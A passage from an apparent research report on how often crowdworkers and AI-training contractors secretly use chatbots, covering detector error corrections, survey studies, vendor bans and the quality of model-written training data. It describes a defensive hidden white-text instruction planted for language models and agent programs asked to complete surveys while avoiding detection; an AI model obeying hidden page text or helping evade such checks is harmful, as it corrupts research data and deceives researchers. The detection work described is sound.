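$$q = \pi d + (1 - \pi) f$$

and solving for π gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

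If a detector catches 80 percent of chatbot-written texts, wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones, and flags 30 percent of a collection overall, the true share of chatbot-written texts is (0.30 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 36 percent. In a collection of 1,000 texts, chatbots would have written about 359, of which the detector would flag 287 and miss 72. It would also flag 13 of the 641 human-written texts, for a total of 300. The flagged count is too low here because the detector misses more chatbot-written texts than it wrongly flags human-written ones.

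The result depends heavily on the two error rates. If the same 30 percent of texts were flagged but the false-positive rate were 10 percent, the true share would be 29 percent. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent and a detection rate of 60 percent, it would be 48 percent.

In the Prolific study, the correction raised the estimate only from 33.3 to 35.4 percent, because the researchers took the error rates from the classifier's training data. A classifier usually makes fewer mistakes on text it trained on than on new text. The paste records allow a rougher check. If every worker who didn't copy and paste wrote the summary unaided, then the 9 percent of those summaries that the classifier flagged were all false positives. With *f* at 9 percent and perfect detection, the formula gives (0.333 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.09), or about 27 percent. GPTZero, which the researchers ran as a second opinion,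 flagged 28.5 percent. So "about a third" may be slightly too high, but all of these estimates are above a quarter.

### What old surveys reveal about a detector

Surveys from before ChatGPT are a good way to measure a detector's false positives, since nearly everything it flags in them must be a mistake. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) collected written answers from four surveys run in 2021 and three run between July 2023 and June 2024. They asked four OpenAI models whether each answer was AI-generated. The last column below applies the correction formula, assuming the model detects every chatbot answer. Its figures are minimums, because the true share would be higher if the model missed any.

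| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Minimum true share in 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

Without the correction, the four models' estimates range from 31 to 56 percent. With it, their minimum estimates range from 20 to 32 percent, even though two of the models had wrongly flagged about four in ten of the older answers.

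The calculation assumes that a model makes false alarms equally often in the old and new surveys, which is doubtful. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 1.2 percent of the answers in one 2021 survey and 13.9 percent in another. In a 2023 survey about energy, GPT-4 flagged 32 percent, which is less than its average for 2021, so the formula would give a negative share of chatbot answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged 49 percent in the same survey, its highest figure in any of the seven surveys. The averages are more trustworthy than the figures for single surveys, but they cover only three recent surveys.

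Zhang, Katoh and Pei also tried a much stricter test, in which they had language models answer most of the surveys' questions in advance and looked for participants' answers with nearly the same meaning. At the strictest setting, the share that matched rose from 0.2 percent before ChatGPT to 2.1 percent after it. This method misses most chatbot use because chatbots rarely give the same answer twice, but it also rarely flags human answers, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the tenfold rise. Some answers were recognizable as chatbot output without a detector. For example, one participant submitted a chatbot's reply that offered help and pointed out that the question was missing.

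### What workers report about themselves

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on Prolific for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, and 34 percent reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Janet Xu first heard about the problem from a colleague who had noticed survey answers that were unusually long, had few typos and were suspiciously nice, without the snark that Xu says human participants usually include.

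Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported use of generative AI stayed about the same, but workers on Mechanical Turk reported using it much more often than those on the other two platforms.

The survey's 34 percent and the classifier's 33 to 35 percent both come from Prolific, but they measure different things, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure. The classifier's figure is a share of texts from one task, whereas the survey's is a share of people, in which somebody who uses a chatbot for one answer in twenty counts as much as somebody who uses it for every answer.

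Different methods give different estimates for the same workers. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* includes a second experiment, mainly about prevention, in which one group of workers faced no restrictions. The classifier estimated that 27.6 percent of this group used chatbots, while 15.8 percent admitted it. A third measure counted only the 10.9 percent who left near-certain evidence, either by finishing impossibly fast or by pasting text that ended with four blank lines, which ChatGPT's website added when a user copied an answer in a certain way. "Impossibly fast" meant faster than reading at 400 words a minute and typing at 80, which works out to 2 minutes and 15 seconds for a 400-word abstract and a 100-word summary.

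The researchers intended the third measure as a lower bound, since a careful chatbot user would leave neither trace. Self-reports miss people who deny using a chatbot. Of the 31 workers in the whole experiment whom the strict measure flagged, only 11 admitted using one, even though the researchers had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay or their account. Many of the 720 workers had just read a request not to use a chatbot, so admitting it meant saying they had ignored that request. The classifier misses people too, since another 31 workers said they had used a chatbot although neither the classifier nor the strict measure had flagged them.

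Some of these contradictions may not involve any error or lie. A worker who asks a chatbot to explain a medical term and then writes the summary alone can truthfully report using a chatbot, even though the text is human-written. Another worker may write a rough summary, paste in the chatbot's polished version, and regard the result as their own writing, though the classifier may well flag it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites an interview study in which 17 participants said they used chatbots to polish their answers rather than to create them.

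### One survey on two platforms in 2025

Xu and Malkin also ran their own comparison by posting the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. All participants lived in the United States, had an approval rate above 98 percent on their platform and received $1.25, equivalent to $15 an hour. The researchers logged copying and pasting and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI.

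In one study, 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8 percent) were suspected of using a chatbot, compared with 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7 percent). Participants counted as suspected users if they admitted it, if they both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere (at least ten words each time), or if they pasted at least once for every open-ended question. The last criterion also catches people who give the chatbot a screenshot instead of copied text.

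The Prolific figure is imprecise because the sample had only 50 participants. Four cases are compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 19 percent. A ten-minute version of the survey on the same platform, for twice the pay, found one suspected user among 50. The gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance in sampling.

On Mechanical Turk, though, chatbots may be only part of a wider problem. About 41 percent of participants there had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. This suggests that some people on Mechanical Turk were working together or using several accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, in which people exchange tips on getting in and buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Litman investigated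 this trade and found that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English. A chatbot would clearly help them when a survey asks for a written answer.

Many suspected chatbot users probably clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them and used a chatbot only for the text boxes. Only 67.4 percent of the suspected users answered an easy reading question correctly, compared with 90.9 percent of the others, although every chatbot the researchers tried got it right.

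Self-reports would have given very different estimates. None of the 150 Prolific participants in the study admitted using AI, although there were signs in the logs that a few of them had. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8 percent admitted it, less than half the share that the researchers suspected, and some of those may have ticked "yes" at random. Zhang, Xu and Alvero had 34 percent report using AI, but they asked about patterns of use, and people admit a habit more easily than something they did in the last five minutes, in a survey they expect to be paid for.

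Xu and Malkin relied on paste records partly because their participants' answers were short. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) points out that the usual detectors are meant for long texts, not for fragments spread across several survey fields.

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Some of the answers had obviously come from a chatbot. But people also copy a word to look it up, so 45 percent is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of chatbot use.

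For their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, and 4.7 percent of the participants tried it anyway. The researchers also hid an instruction to use the word "hazelnut" in white text on the page, which a person wouldn't see but a language model would read. The word appeared in the answer in 1.6 percent of cases. This trap catches only participants who pass the hidden text to a model and don't remove the odd word afterward. Rilla and colleagues present all these numbers as an illustration rather than a measurement.

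In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers had seen chatbot use in their data.

### Programs that take the whole survey

These studies mostly deal with people who move text between a chatbot and a form. A newer concern is software that opens the page, reads the questions and fills in everything by itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a program and showed that its answers could pass for a person's. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. His experiment doesn't measure how many paid participants use such programs.

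Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two related articles overstate their case and mix up distinct risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Two of the reply's five authors declare ties to Prolific, one as an employee and one as a former adviser, and both also co-wrote the 2023 experiments on Prolific.

Counts so far are low, with one exception. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of 13 companies that supply survey participants. Across 12 of them, fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses contained probable non-human text. At the thirteenth, about 16 percent of 400 responses did, or around 64, which is more than the other 12 companies had combined. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool, so it has a commercial interest in the result, though the wide gap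 between suppliers matches what Xu and Malkin found.

Xu and Malkin saw no sign of such programs among their participants in the summer of 2025, when few were available to the public. In February 2026, they tested three commercial ones, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, on their own survey. In the version with no special restrictions, the programs completed 38 of 90 attempts. Google's refused every time because the consent form called for authentic human responses. The other two refused more often when told to avoid detection. Programs that finished nearly always ticked the box saying they had used AI. These refusals offer limited protection, because a worker who wanted to cheat could write better instructions or choose a tool less likely to refuse.

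### Do the 2023 figures apply to other writing tasks?

The studies with a known collection date are easier to compare side by side.

| Collected | Platform | Text | Method | Chatbot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summaries | Purpose-built classifier | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | Summaries | Purpose-built classifier | 33–35% |
| July 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Survey answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo, uncorrected | 49% |
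| March 2024 | Prolific | Survey answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo, uncorrected | 18% |
| June 2024 | Mechanical Turk | Survey answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo, uncorrected | 25% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Survey answers | Pasting and self-reports | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | Survey answers | Pasting and self-reports | 84% |

The Prolific figures fall over time, but this doesn't show that workers there have given up chatbots, because the tasks and methods differ. The first figure is for long summaries of difficult texts, and the last is for short opinions about drones. The simplest way to find a trend would be to repeat the 2023 summarization task with current models and workers, which nobody seems to have done.

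The rate of chatbot use probably depends heavily on the task. A medical abstract contains all the information needed to summarize it, the summary must be at least 100 words long, and workers don't have to give their own views. A question about drones calls for an opinion, which most people can type in a sentence. Writing demonstrations is more like summarizing, because the prompt is usually self-contained, the answer may run to several paragraphs, and the worker can paste the whole task into a chatbot. For demonstrations that crowdworkers write without rules or checks, a third is therefore a more sensible starting guess than 8 percent, though none of these studies measured chatbot use in demonstration writing.

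Xu and Malkin paid the same rate on both platforms and found a tenfold difference in chatbot use, so something other than pay must be responsible, such as how the platforms vet workers or what happens to those who cheat. The 2023 task on Mechanical Turk paid the same hourly rate as the drone survey, by its researchers' estimate. None of these studies varied the hourly rate on a single platform, so they can't show whether workers paid 50 dollars an hour would behave differently.

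Changes since 2023 have encouraged chatbot use in some ways and discouraged it in others. In the Prolific experiments, workers who said they often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task, and younger workers were also slightly more likely to do so. If chatbots have become a habit for more people since then, use in paid tasks has probably grown too. Chatbots also save more time now that they can read a screenshot or work inside the browser. But the chance of detection has risen as well, at least on some platforms, because researchers now expect chatbot use, more of them look for it, and Prolific offers them a tool for checking whether answers are authentic.

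The 2023 studies also differ from real data collection in how much each person wrote. Nearly everyone submitted a single summary, so the share of workers who used a chatbot was about the same as the share of texts written with one. A company that collects demonstrations usually lets each worker take on many tasks, so faster workers can complete more of them. In the second Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using a chatbot took 21.9 percent less time than the others. If a third of workers save that much time and everyone works the same number of hours, chatbot users write about 39 percent of the texts, or half of them if a chatbot halves the time each text takes.

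Chatbot users aren't always faster, though. In the drone survey, respondents whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but one would expect the opposite if chatbots saved time. People who switch between several surveys or struggle with English may be slow even with a chatbot, but still use one to avoid doing the writing themselves.

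## Do contractors who write training data for AI companies use chatbots too?

Some contractors use chatbots for their paid work, even though their vendors forbid it. A worker on Scale AI's platform Outlier has admitted doing so, Mercor says it removes people for it, and internal documents show supervisors trying to stop the practice. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on these contractors like the ones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The evidence consists of leaked documents, mostly anonymous interviews, and company statements. Much of it concerns work other than writing demonstrations, such as rating a model's answers or inventing prompts that a model can't handle.

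### What the vendors forbid

Outlier's *Community Guidelines* (2023), which took effect on 15 May that year, required contractors to complete every task by themselves. They could not use other people's help, "technological automation such as bots or scripts", or third-party materials and tools unless an administrator specifically required it. A later version of Outlier's *Community Guidelines* extends the same rule to Remotasks and every other Scale AI platform. Neither version mentions chatbots by name, but a chatbot is plainly a third-party tool.

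The ban seems to be industry-wide. An English-language feature reposted under the Chinese title *你可能會是下個目標* draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, including Katya, the former content marketer who wrote ideal answers for Mercor. According to the feature, all data companies strictly forbid using AI because they sell verified human expertise. Employees of these companies described a constant battle to keep AI text out.

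### Chatbot text in Scale AI's work for Google

The best documents on contractors' use of chatbots come from Bulba Experts, a Scale AI programme that produced training data for Google and was meant to employ specialists in the relevant fields. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents from the programme and published its findings in June 2025. According to Landymore's account of them in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contractors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with what Scale's staff called spam, which included "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

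The last item on that list may be close to demonstration writing. Some workers in *你可能會是下個目標* had to explain every step toward an ideal answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself, which produces a "reasoning trace" for a model to follow later. If the thought processes in Bulba Experts served the same purpose, a model may have trained on them directly. But contractors also write out their reasoning to justify a rating, and a model wouldn't normally imitate that text.

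A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contractors' work, told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees. Someone without the degree would have had little choice but to guess or ask a chatbot. The manager also recalled that another Scale team once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team, and said there weren't enough people to track spammers down. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

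Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text, so the problem was more than a few isolated cases. But the figure of 800 is weak evidence of its size, because it is one person's recollection, includes people who wrote gibberish or false information, and comes without the total number of contractors.

A spokesperson for Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The spokesperson didn't deny in this reply that contractors submitted chatbot text. The dispute is about how much of it Google received, and neither Scale nor its former workers said how many items the safeguards caught or missed.

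Business Insider found more signs of enforcement in 85 Scale documents that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that some spreadsheets marked contractors as "cheating", while others listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Contractors can cheat without using a chatbot, and the mistaken bans show that a ban doesn't prove a contractor did anything wrong.

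### What the workers admit

New Scientist spoke in June 2026 to workers who had used chatbots against the rules. HuffPost Greece relays the accounts of three of them under the names Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice said the practice was very widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear instructions against it and visibly tried to catch people, but she didn't believe they could stop it. She thought only the most careless get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the patterns that give it away. She felt no guilt, and blamed low pay and projects that end without warning.

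Bob used AI for his training tasks although the rules forbade it, and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His platform was Outlier, according to English excerpts that Infrapink and others posted in an online forum. A program called Hubstaff took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and Bob searched them for signs of AI. He found ChatGPT minimized or open in other browser tabs, and folders whose names revealed what the worker was doing. He said management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban.

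Carol began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of making a mistake and losing her income. After that it became easier to run everything through one. Many of her current projects involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help write the scenario and another for the files that go with it. The rules of a vendor like Outlier prohibit using a chatbot either to check work or to help produce it.

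Time pressure played a similar role for a retail expert in *你可能會是下個目標*, who had to write requests for business dashboards that would make a model fail. The target time for one task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to rework her prompt so that the two chatbots couldn't answer it. Then she had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if so, make it sound more human.

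The speakers are credible about their own chatbot use, since they gain nothing by admitting to a breach of contract. Like the interviews about pay and time limits, their accounts can't show how common the practice is, and Alice can only infer what her colleagues do. HuffPost Greece includes no reply from Outlier or any other company. The texts that Carol and the retail expert describe are scenarios and prompts, which a developer would use as tasks for a model rather than as answers for it to imitate.

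### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

Contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI, according to *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 22 September 2026. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, all anonymous because they weren't permitted to talk to the press. According to one document, more than ten thousand contractors work on some projects. Another sets rules for contractors who review their colleagues' work and look for signs of AI, and forbids them to use AI themselves.

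Two of the three contractors said people had been "fired or offboarded" for using AI. One of them saw colleagues use it "all the time", and said "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. A contractor who admitted to using AI as "a little boost" showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. A company spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. The spokesperson did not say how many people Mercor had removed. OpenAI did not give a detailed public reply in the report, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

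Most of the work in these reports is rating and reviewing, not writing demonstrations. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. For each conversation, they summarize what the user was trying to do, then critique several replies and rate them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. A chatbot could do all of this. But ratings normally influence a model through a reward model, so a contractor who copies a chatbot's ratings passes on its preferences rather than its wording. None of the dismissed contractors is known to have written example answers.

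A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes chose between answers at random or deliberately chose the worst one. A vendor that compares contractors' choices should find this easier to detect than chatbot use.

### When the account holder isn't the writer

Vendors can only screen or dismiss the person they know about, who may not be the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in contractors' accounts. Pay on platforms such as Outlier depends on the account's country, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through a European or North American account. Some workers buy such an account, while others work on one as "taskers" and split the pay with its owner. Advertisements in Facebook groups offered accounts for Outlier and several other platforms, including Prolific.

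The reporters, who investigated during a fellowship in 2024 and 2025, tested the trade under false names. One of them posed as a resident of Spain and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start an Outlier registration. The man used the reporter's Spanish phone number and routed his traffic through a home internet connection in Spain (a "residential proxy", which is harder to recognize than a VPN). The reporters ended the experiment when Outlier asked for a photo ID. This check would not have stopped the scheme if the Spanish resident had been willing to provide one.

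In another test, a reporter paid 70 dollars for an account that supposedly earned 35 dollars an hour, then another 30 for extra software. The seller demanded 50 more and never delivered, so at least some sellers in this market are swindling their buyers.

The reporters also advertised for taskers and offered them 40 percent of an account's earnings. One man from India tried to sell them his own account, and six people from Kenya were interested in the work. One of the six showed evidence that he had worked on a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half the pay. Another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

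Outlier said in a statement that every contributor must pass identity verification, and that it uses behavioural signals and fraud detection to find suspicious accounts, which it investigates and deactivates where necessary. It did not directly answer whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the tasks. Its published rules forbid sharing, buying and selling accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany told AlgorithmWatch that the platform had begun banning significantly more people.

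None of the taskers told the reporters that they used a chatbot, and one stressed that poor work gets accounts suspended. Still, the arrangement weakens two reasons not to use a chatbot. The platform checked the owner's qualifications rather than the tasker's, so the tasker may need help with the subject or the language. The tasker also loses less from a ban than an owner with only one account, since the tasker can look for another. If an account earning 35 dollars an hour really were available for 100 dollars, a tasker who bought it outright would recover the price in about three hours.

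### Why the dismissals don't give a rate

Undisclosed chatbot use therefore occurs at more than one vendor, and the vendors take action against it. No data vendor or AI developer appears to have published what share of demonstrations this affects, and the reports don't contain the figures needed to calculate it.

Even an exact count of dismissals would not be enough to estimate how many contractors use chatbots. Suppose a vendor has 10,000 contractors on a project and removes 100 of them for using a chatbot. It could be that 1 percent used one and the vendor caught them all, or that 20 percent did and the vendor caught one in twenty. Telling these cases apart would require knowing the detection rate and the false-positive rate of the vendor's checks.

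The share of workers who use chatbots may also differ from the share of texts written with them. Vendors know how many items each person submitted and could check a random sample of those items, but they have a commercial reason not to publish an unfavourable result.

### Would contractors use chatbots less than crowdworkers?

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* estimates that workers used chatbots for about a third of summaries on Prolific. That figure may not apply to contractors who write demonstrations, because they usually work under different conditions from someone who summarizes an abstract for a dollar. The two groups aren't completely separate, though. The research organisation SOMO classes Mercor and Scale AI as crowdwork platforms because large pools of online workers complete tasks there per project or per task.

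Effective vetting should reduce chatbot use, because real specialists have less need of a chatbot's knowledge. Katya had to pass an interview with an AI system and agree to a background check. When vetting fails, as former workers say it did in Bulba Experts, chatbot use may rise instead, because people face questions they can't answer on their own. That rarely happens to crowdworkers filling out short surveys.

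Contractors also work under closer surveillance. Researchers on Prolific can log what a worker pastes into their page, whereas Hubstaff can record the whole screen. Accounts differ on how vendors use these records. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a source at Scale AI said that Hubstaff was meant to ensure correct pay, not to monitor people actively, which is hard to reconcile with Bob's description of his job. Screenshots also don't show a chatbot used on a phone. A gap in the record is poor evidence of chatbot use, because some workers switch the software off for other reasons. A television writer in *你可能會是下個目標* turned it off while he read instructions, so that he would appear to work faster.

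Higher pay is a less obvious deterrent than it seems. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives a rate of more than 50 dollars an hour for Project Lily, though an Outlier contractor told AlgorithmWatch that his earnings had fallen below the national minimum wage. In the simple model of a shortcut from the first section, doubling the hourly rate doubles both the gain from cheating and the value of the work that a ban takes away. The break-even penalty, measured in hours of honest pay, depends only on the time saved and the chance of detection:

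$$\text{break-even penalty in hours} = \frac{t - s}{p}$$

Suppose a task has a fixed price and takes eight hours of careful work, or four with a chatbot. If the vendor catches one in twenty of these shortcuts, the penalty has to be worth 4 / 0.05 = 80 hours of pay to deter them, or 4,000 dollars at 50 dollars an hour. A contractor who could earn 20 dollars an hour elsewhere loses only 30 dollars for each hour of work that a ban takes away, so the ban would have to take away about 133 hours. High pay does deter shortcuts if the worker has no comparable job and expects the project to last.

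The calculation also shows why shortcuts are tempting on long tasks. For the four-minute summary, at the same rate of detection, a penalty of only 40 minutes' pay was enough to deter a shortcut that saved two minutes. But the chance of detection is probably higher for long tasks than for a crowdworker's summary, because vendors have more reason to inspect a text that took hours and cost hundreds of dollars, and at Mercor other workers reviewed what Katya's team wrote.

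Some of these tasks are hard to do with a chatbot. AI companies sometimes want only prompts that their own model gets wrong, together with an ideal answer. If the contractor uses a similar model to write that answer, it may well fail too, and a reviewer with a list of requirements has a good chance of noticing. This protection is weaker when the contractor can use a stronger model from another company, or when the answer needs only a few corrections. There is no such protection for ordinary prompts, which any current chatbot can answer fluently.

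## What does a model learn when a chatbot wrote the demonstrations?

A fluent chatbot answer to an ordinary prompt may be good training data, even if the contractor promised human writing. That depends on how chatbot text differs from what people write and what a model learns from those differences.

### More key terms, less variety

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* compares summaries of medical abstracts that a classifier labeled as human-written or chatbot-written. The researchers marked the key terms in each abstract describing the study's participants, treatment and outcome. The chatbot summaries kept 40.1 percent of these terms and the human ones 31.2 percent. The difference was similar when the researchers sorted the summaries by the workers' own reports or by near-certain traces of chatbot use. This measure agreed well with people's ratings of quality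 in the older study that introduced it.

The measure favors copying, because replacing a technical term with a plainer one may lower a summary's score. The human summaries still scored lower, even though they more often contained long passages from the abstract.

The chatbot summaries were also more alike. Summaries of the same abstract were compared using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "The trial enrolled 200 adults with asthma" and "The trial included 200 adults who had asthma" share five words in order. The sentences have seven and eight words, so the usual version of the score is 2 × 5 / (7 + 8), or 67 percent. Chatbot summaries averaged 45.6 percent and human ones 27.1 percent. The gap was smaller on BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words (91.4 for chatbot summaries and 87.4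 for human ones). The labels may explain some of the difference, because a classifier is best at recognizing typical chatbot text and may have put the more unusual chatbot summaries in the human group.

*SCAR* (2024), a paper on choosing training data by style, reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to instructions kept returning to bullet points and the same transitional phrases, while human answers varied more. When asked about sorting algorithms, the model predictably offered merge sort or quicksort, but people sometimes named unusual ones such as Stooge sort, which is very slow.

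### How an average can hide a third of the data

These homogeneity scores compare chatbot summaries only with each other, and human summaries only with each other. A real dataset also contains mixed pairs, which the researchers didn't score. If π is the share of chatbot texts, the average over all pairs is

$$\bar h = \pi^2 h_{\text{chatbot}} + (1-\pi)^2 h_{\text{human}} + 2\pi(1-\pi)\, h_{\text{mixed}}$$

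If chatbots wrote one third of the texts, only one pair in nine consists of two chatbot texts. If mixed pairs are as dissimilar as human pairs, average similarity rises from 27.1 percent to only 29.2 percent. If mixed pairs fall halfway between human pairs and chatbot pairs, it rises to 33.3 percent. Someone without a clean sample for comparison would hardly notice the smaller increase, and might attribute the larger one to the choice of prompts.

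(The formula in the preprint of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* divides by the number of summaries instead of the number of pairs. With about 45 summaries per abstract, that would give the human group a score of several hundred percent, so the reported figures are almost certainly averages over pairs.)

Comparing individual pairs of answers would reveal more than the average similarity does, because the chatbot pairs would be unusually similar. But this requires several answers to the same prompt, and demonstration sets usually have only one. As with the templates discussed earlier, a model trained on this mixture would still write in the chatbot's style about a third of the time.

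The researchers didn't train a model on their summaries, so their results don't show how the chatbot texts would affect one. In the experiments below, researchers did train models, but on answers they generated openly rather than on demonstrations that paid writers secretly took from a chatbot. Secret use probably produces messier data, because contractors may use several chatbots, edit only some of the answers, and get help mostly with the hardest prompts, where mistakes are difficult to spot.

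### Model-written answers can teach better

For some tasks, a model learns more from another model's answers than from human ones. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer questions from five datasets for which people had already written full solutions or explanations. They then fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-Chat, on each set of answers. The mathematics and common-sense tasks had 1,000 training questions each, and the programming tasks had fewer. The table gives the accuracy on new questions from the same dataset.

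| Task | Student model | Trained on human answers | Trained on GPT-4's | Trained on Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| | Llama | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | Mistral | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| | Llama | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| Common sense (ECQA) | Mistral | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| | Llama | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
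| Programming (HumanEval) | Mistral | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| | Llama | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| Programming (MBPP) | Mistral | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| | Llama | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |

Training on model-written answers gave better results in all but one case, though some of the margins are tiny. On GSM8K, the human answers barely raised Mistral's score from the 41.3 percent it had before any fine-tuning. Training on human explanations of common-sense questions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score to 25.8 percent, while training on GPT-4's explanations raised it to 46.2. But when the Llama model trained on algebra, the human solutions left it slightly better at GSM8K than the model-written ones did.

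One possible reason is that chatbots spell out more steps. GPT-4's algebra solutions were about twice as long as the human ones. But when Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for even more detailed solutions, Mistral's algebra accuracy dropped from 30.2 to 23.9 percent. They argue that it also matters how well the student model could already predict the text, which they measured by its perplexity before training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step. For both student models, model-written answers had much lower perplexity than human ones.

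To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers, changing the wording but not the content, and sorted the versions by perplexity. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3 percent with the more predictable wording (average perplexity 2.10) and 23.1 percent with the less predictable wording (4.66). On common sense, the Llama model scored about the same with both. A surprising paraphrase may also be clumsier or less exact, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

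In another experiment, Mistral rewrote the human GSM8K solutions in its own style, without help from a stronger model, and the researchers kept the 73.7 percent that still reached the right answer. Training on these gave 51.0 percent accuracy, compared with 43.4 percent for the full set of human solutions.

The 2025 follow-up *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* found that choosing training answers by plain perplexity can select the wrong ones. A better method is to show the model one of its own answers as an example of style, then measure how predictable the candidate answer is. In that study, a Mistral model did best on GSM8K with step-by-step solutions, whereas in Ren and colleagues' experiments it did slightly better with GPT-4's direct answers. So the best style for training answers is hard to predict, even for one small model and one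 dataset.

All of these tasks have right or wrong answers, and the human solutions, which came from existing datasets, were often terse. Both students had already been trained as chatbots, which may have made chatbot prose especially familiar to them. The results show that a demonstration isn't necessarily worse because a model wrote it, but not whether a chatbot's advice on a deposit dispute would be better training data than a tenant lawyer's.

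### Copying the style without the knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. The collection included about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with bots on Discord.

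The trained models did well in human ratings but poorly on tests of knowledge. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT scored 31. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 before this training to 10 afterward, and the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15. Using a larger pretrained model helped, but adding more training data of the same kind didn't.

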